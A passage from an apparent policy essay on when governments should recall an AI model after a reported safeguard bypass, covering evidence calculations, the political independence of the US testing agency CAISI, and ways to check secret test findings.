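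The gain shrinks if the laboratory relies on the company's report. Suppose it works from the company's transcripts, and so repeats the company's conclusion half the time and reaches its own the other half. It would then flag 144 dangerous models and 1,029 safe ones. A positive result would raise the chance that a model is dangerous to only about 12%, which barely justifies a recall, and about seven in eight recalls would be of safe models. If the laboratory repeated the company's conclusion more than about two-thirds of the time, the chance of danger would stay below 10% even after a positive result, so the test could never change the decision.

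| Second test | Chance of danger if positive | Chance of danger if negative | Cost of mistakes (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stays at 7.5% | Stays at 7.5% | 1,440 |
| Independent of the report | 57% | 1.7% | 386 |
| Repeats the report half of the time | 12% | 1.7% | 1,173 |
| Always repeats the report | 7.5% | Never negative | 1,440 |

The officials who felt they had "proof" in June had consulted the NSA. If its analysts only read Amazon's report and agreed with it, they added almost nothing to the evidence, like the laboratory in the last row. If they reproduced the bypass on Fable 5 and tried to extend it, their opinion was far stronger evidence. Similarly, if the five or more other companies that called officials had all heard about Amazon's bypass, their calls together added little to Amazon's.

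Weak evidence also leaves more room for prejudice. An official who starts at 3% instead of 2% reaches 11% after the company's report and orders a recall at once. Nobody can measure a one-percentage-point difference in advance, and dislike of a company could easily account for it. After the independent test, both officials would make the same decision, whatever the result.

A short suspension may need less evidence than a recall. If, for example, three days offline would do one unit of harm and attackers might do 19 units in that time, the threshold falls to 5%. The company's report alone would then justify taking the model offline while the laboratory works.

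Bringing the model back is harder to justify. Suppose the independent test was positive and the developer then repairs the model. If officials assume the repair did nothing, a clean result from another independent test of the same quality lowers the chance of danger from 57% to 22%, which is still too high. If they think the repair had an even chance of working, the same result lowers it to about 8%, and the model can return. The decision may therefore depend on how much officials trust the repair, which the developer's engineers understand best.

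### Independence from politics

The calculation assumes the laboratory's error rates are known, but in a real dispute other people have to believe them. A developer that doubts a finding will fight it instead of repairing the model. A court may refuse to uphold it, and allied governments may leave the model on sale in their own countries. If the laboratory depends on developers, the public may also suspect it of playing down dangers. If it answers to politicians, people may suspect it of exaggerating the faults of companies the government dislikes and overlooking the faults of those it favors.

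In June, administration officials viewed a security expert whom Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios, and this distrust probably made them less likely to take the expert's opinion seriously. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told PBS that officials had released little to the public about what Amazon had found.

CAISI could have been a referee, since it had technical staff and a record of publishing its results. But on 9 June, the day Fable 5 went on sale, the Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI could keep testing and share results within the government.

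On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and asked for it to work with CAISI, so his letter is hard to dismiss as an attack by the president's opponents.

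CAISI has since moved closer to the White House. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials there to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two to help manage CAISI. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in a story on ABC News, that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story relies on two anonymous former government officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

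There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. A White House official told The Information that it was needed because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor, and others told the Associated Press that it could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry, though none of these reports identifies an altered finding.

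Who can edit the results of CAISI's tests matters more than where its staff work. Staff could brief the White House as often as it liked if they first signed a written finding and sent a copy to the relevant committees of Congress. Officials could still overrule the finding but not rewrite it. A written finding would also help allied governments. The European Commission, for example, could hardly defend a recall in the EU courts by citing an American test it had never seen.

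### Secrecy and ways to check secret findings

Officials have good reasons to keep some results secret. Attackers can use a full account of a jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Foreign spies can learn which weights to steal from a report that one model is unusually good at hacking into power stations. Budd accepts in his letter that America's adversaries may try to steal the technology. Developers might also show CAISI less if they expected findings about their unreleased models to be published.

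These reasons justify withholding prompts, working attacks and test questions. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the number of attempts, the model version or the conclusion, and they hardly apply to the government's voluntary testing framework. The White House had still not released that framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In July, Whitford (2026) found in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that both technology companies and policy groups were worried about how little the government was telling them.

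Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued federal agencies to obtain the AI testing framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon released 132 pages of records, but they disclosed very little of the framework (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents anyway.

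A published summary would address most of the security concerns. It could give the model's version, the tester's level of access, the general type of attack, the numbers of attempts and successes, and the results for rival models. AISI's published findings on Fable 5 and its Zero Energy report contain much of this information without instructions for repeating the attacks. CAISI could publish more detail once the developer had fixed the fault, as security researchers commonly do with ordinary software.

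Outsiders with security clearances could examine the parts that have to stay secret. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US federal watchdog whose members can read classified files, did this for the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and published a report in January 2014. The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and a majority recommended ending the programme. The report let the public judge the programme without exposing the agency's current operations.

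In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Reviewers of AI recalls would need stronger protection from dismissal, though it is uncertain how much the courts would let Congress give them.

A small panel of experts with security clearances and no financial ties to developers could read the full test results within a few days of a recall order and publish a short opinion on whether the results support it. In an emergency, the order would take effect before the panel's review. The panel should also review the tests used to decide whether a recalled model can return, because a company and a government that have just settled a dispute have little reason to look for faults in the fix.
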